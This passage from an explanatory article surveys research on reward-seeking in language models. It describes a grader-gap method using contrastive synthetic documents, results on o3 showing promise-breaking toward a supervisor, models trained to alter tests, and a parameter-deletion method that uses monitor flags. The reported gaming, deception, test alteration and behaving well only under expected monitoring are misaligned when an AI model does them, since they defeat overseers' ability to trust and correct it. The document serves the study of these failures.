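If a policy behaved well under a sound reward, developers still shouldn't assume it is safe to train with a flawed one again. Penalizing a model's written reasoning can hide a problem instead of removing it.

### Testing whether a model aims at its grader

An honest policy and one that aims for the grader's approval behave alike whenever the grader rewards honest work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

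They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy received the reverse. Neither set showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies could not simply imitate an example. The measure is

grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of the same style when the other party prefers it

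If the first copy uses a style 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points toward the grader's preference. It matters that the grader's and users' preferences conflict, because a model that learned only about the grader's might infer that users wanted the same thing. Putting the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might not believe them or might recognize that it is being tested.

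The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, one for every combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew during the run, while the gaps among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less.

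Another test measured the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

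In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it saw any of the documents, so most of the effect came from the model's belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made it keep a promise it would normally have broken.

Reward hacking appears to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks in which they learned to alter the tests. On one coding style, the average grader gap was 86 points for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for Redwood's version and 2 for the original.

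The method isn't fully reliable. The researchers checked it on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified all three correctly on short programming tasks, but on three other evaluations the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users. The o3 results also come from a single training run.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues argue that training against misbehavior may only update a model's beliefs about what earns reward. They did not test filters, but their results suggest that a filter could fail in a similar way. A policy that tries to satisfy its grader could treat the filter as part of the grader. It would then behave well wherever it expected the filter to apply, and its behavior elsewhere would be hard to predict.

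### Removing what the flagged outputs taught

Ward and colleagues propose using the monitor without letting it affect the reward. They add two new sets of parameters to the policy and freeze the rest. Ordinary outputs update both sets, and flagged outputs update only one, which the researchers delete after training. Flagging an output doesn't change its reward, so the policy gets no extra reward for satisfying the monitor.

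On the arithmetic puzzle, this reduced every kind of gaming almost to zero. On a version without loopholes, the finished policy's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Deleting the same parameters without first directing the flagged outputs to them left gaming at about 22%, so the method needed the monitor's flags to work.

The undetectable kinds of gaming never spread during this training. One likely reason is that the detectable kind still earned full reward, so training put little pressure on the policy to find another. If so, the method depends on a monitor that detects whichever exploit the policy finds first, as this one did by design. The researchers also trained the policy on a second set of programming problems without loopholes, but a developer may have no equivalent for tasks that need a model judge.
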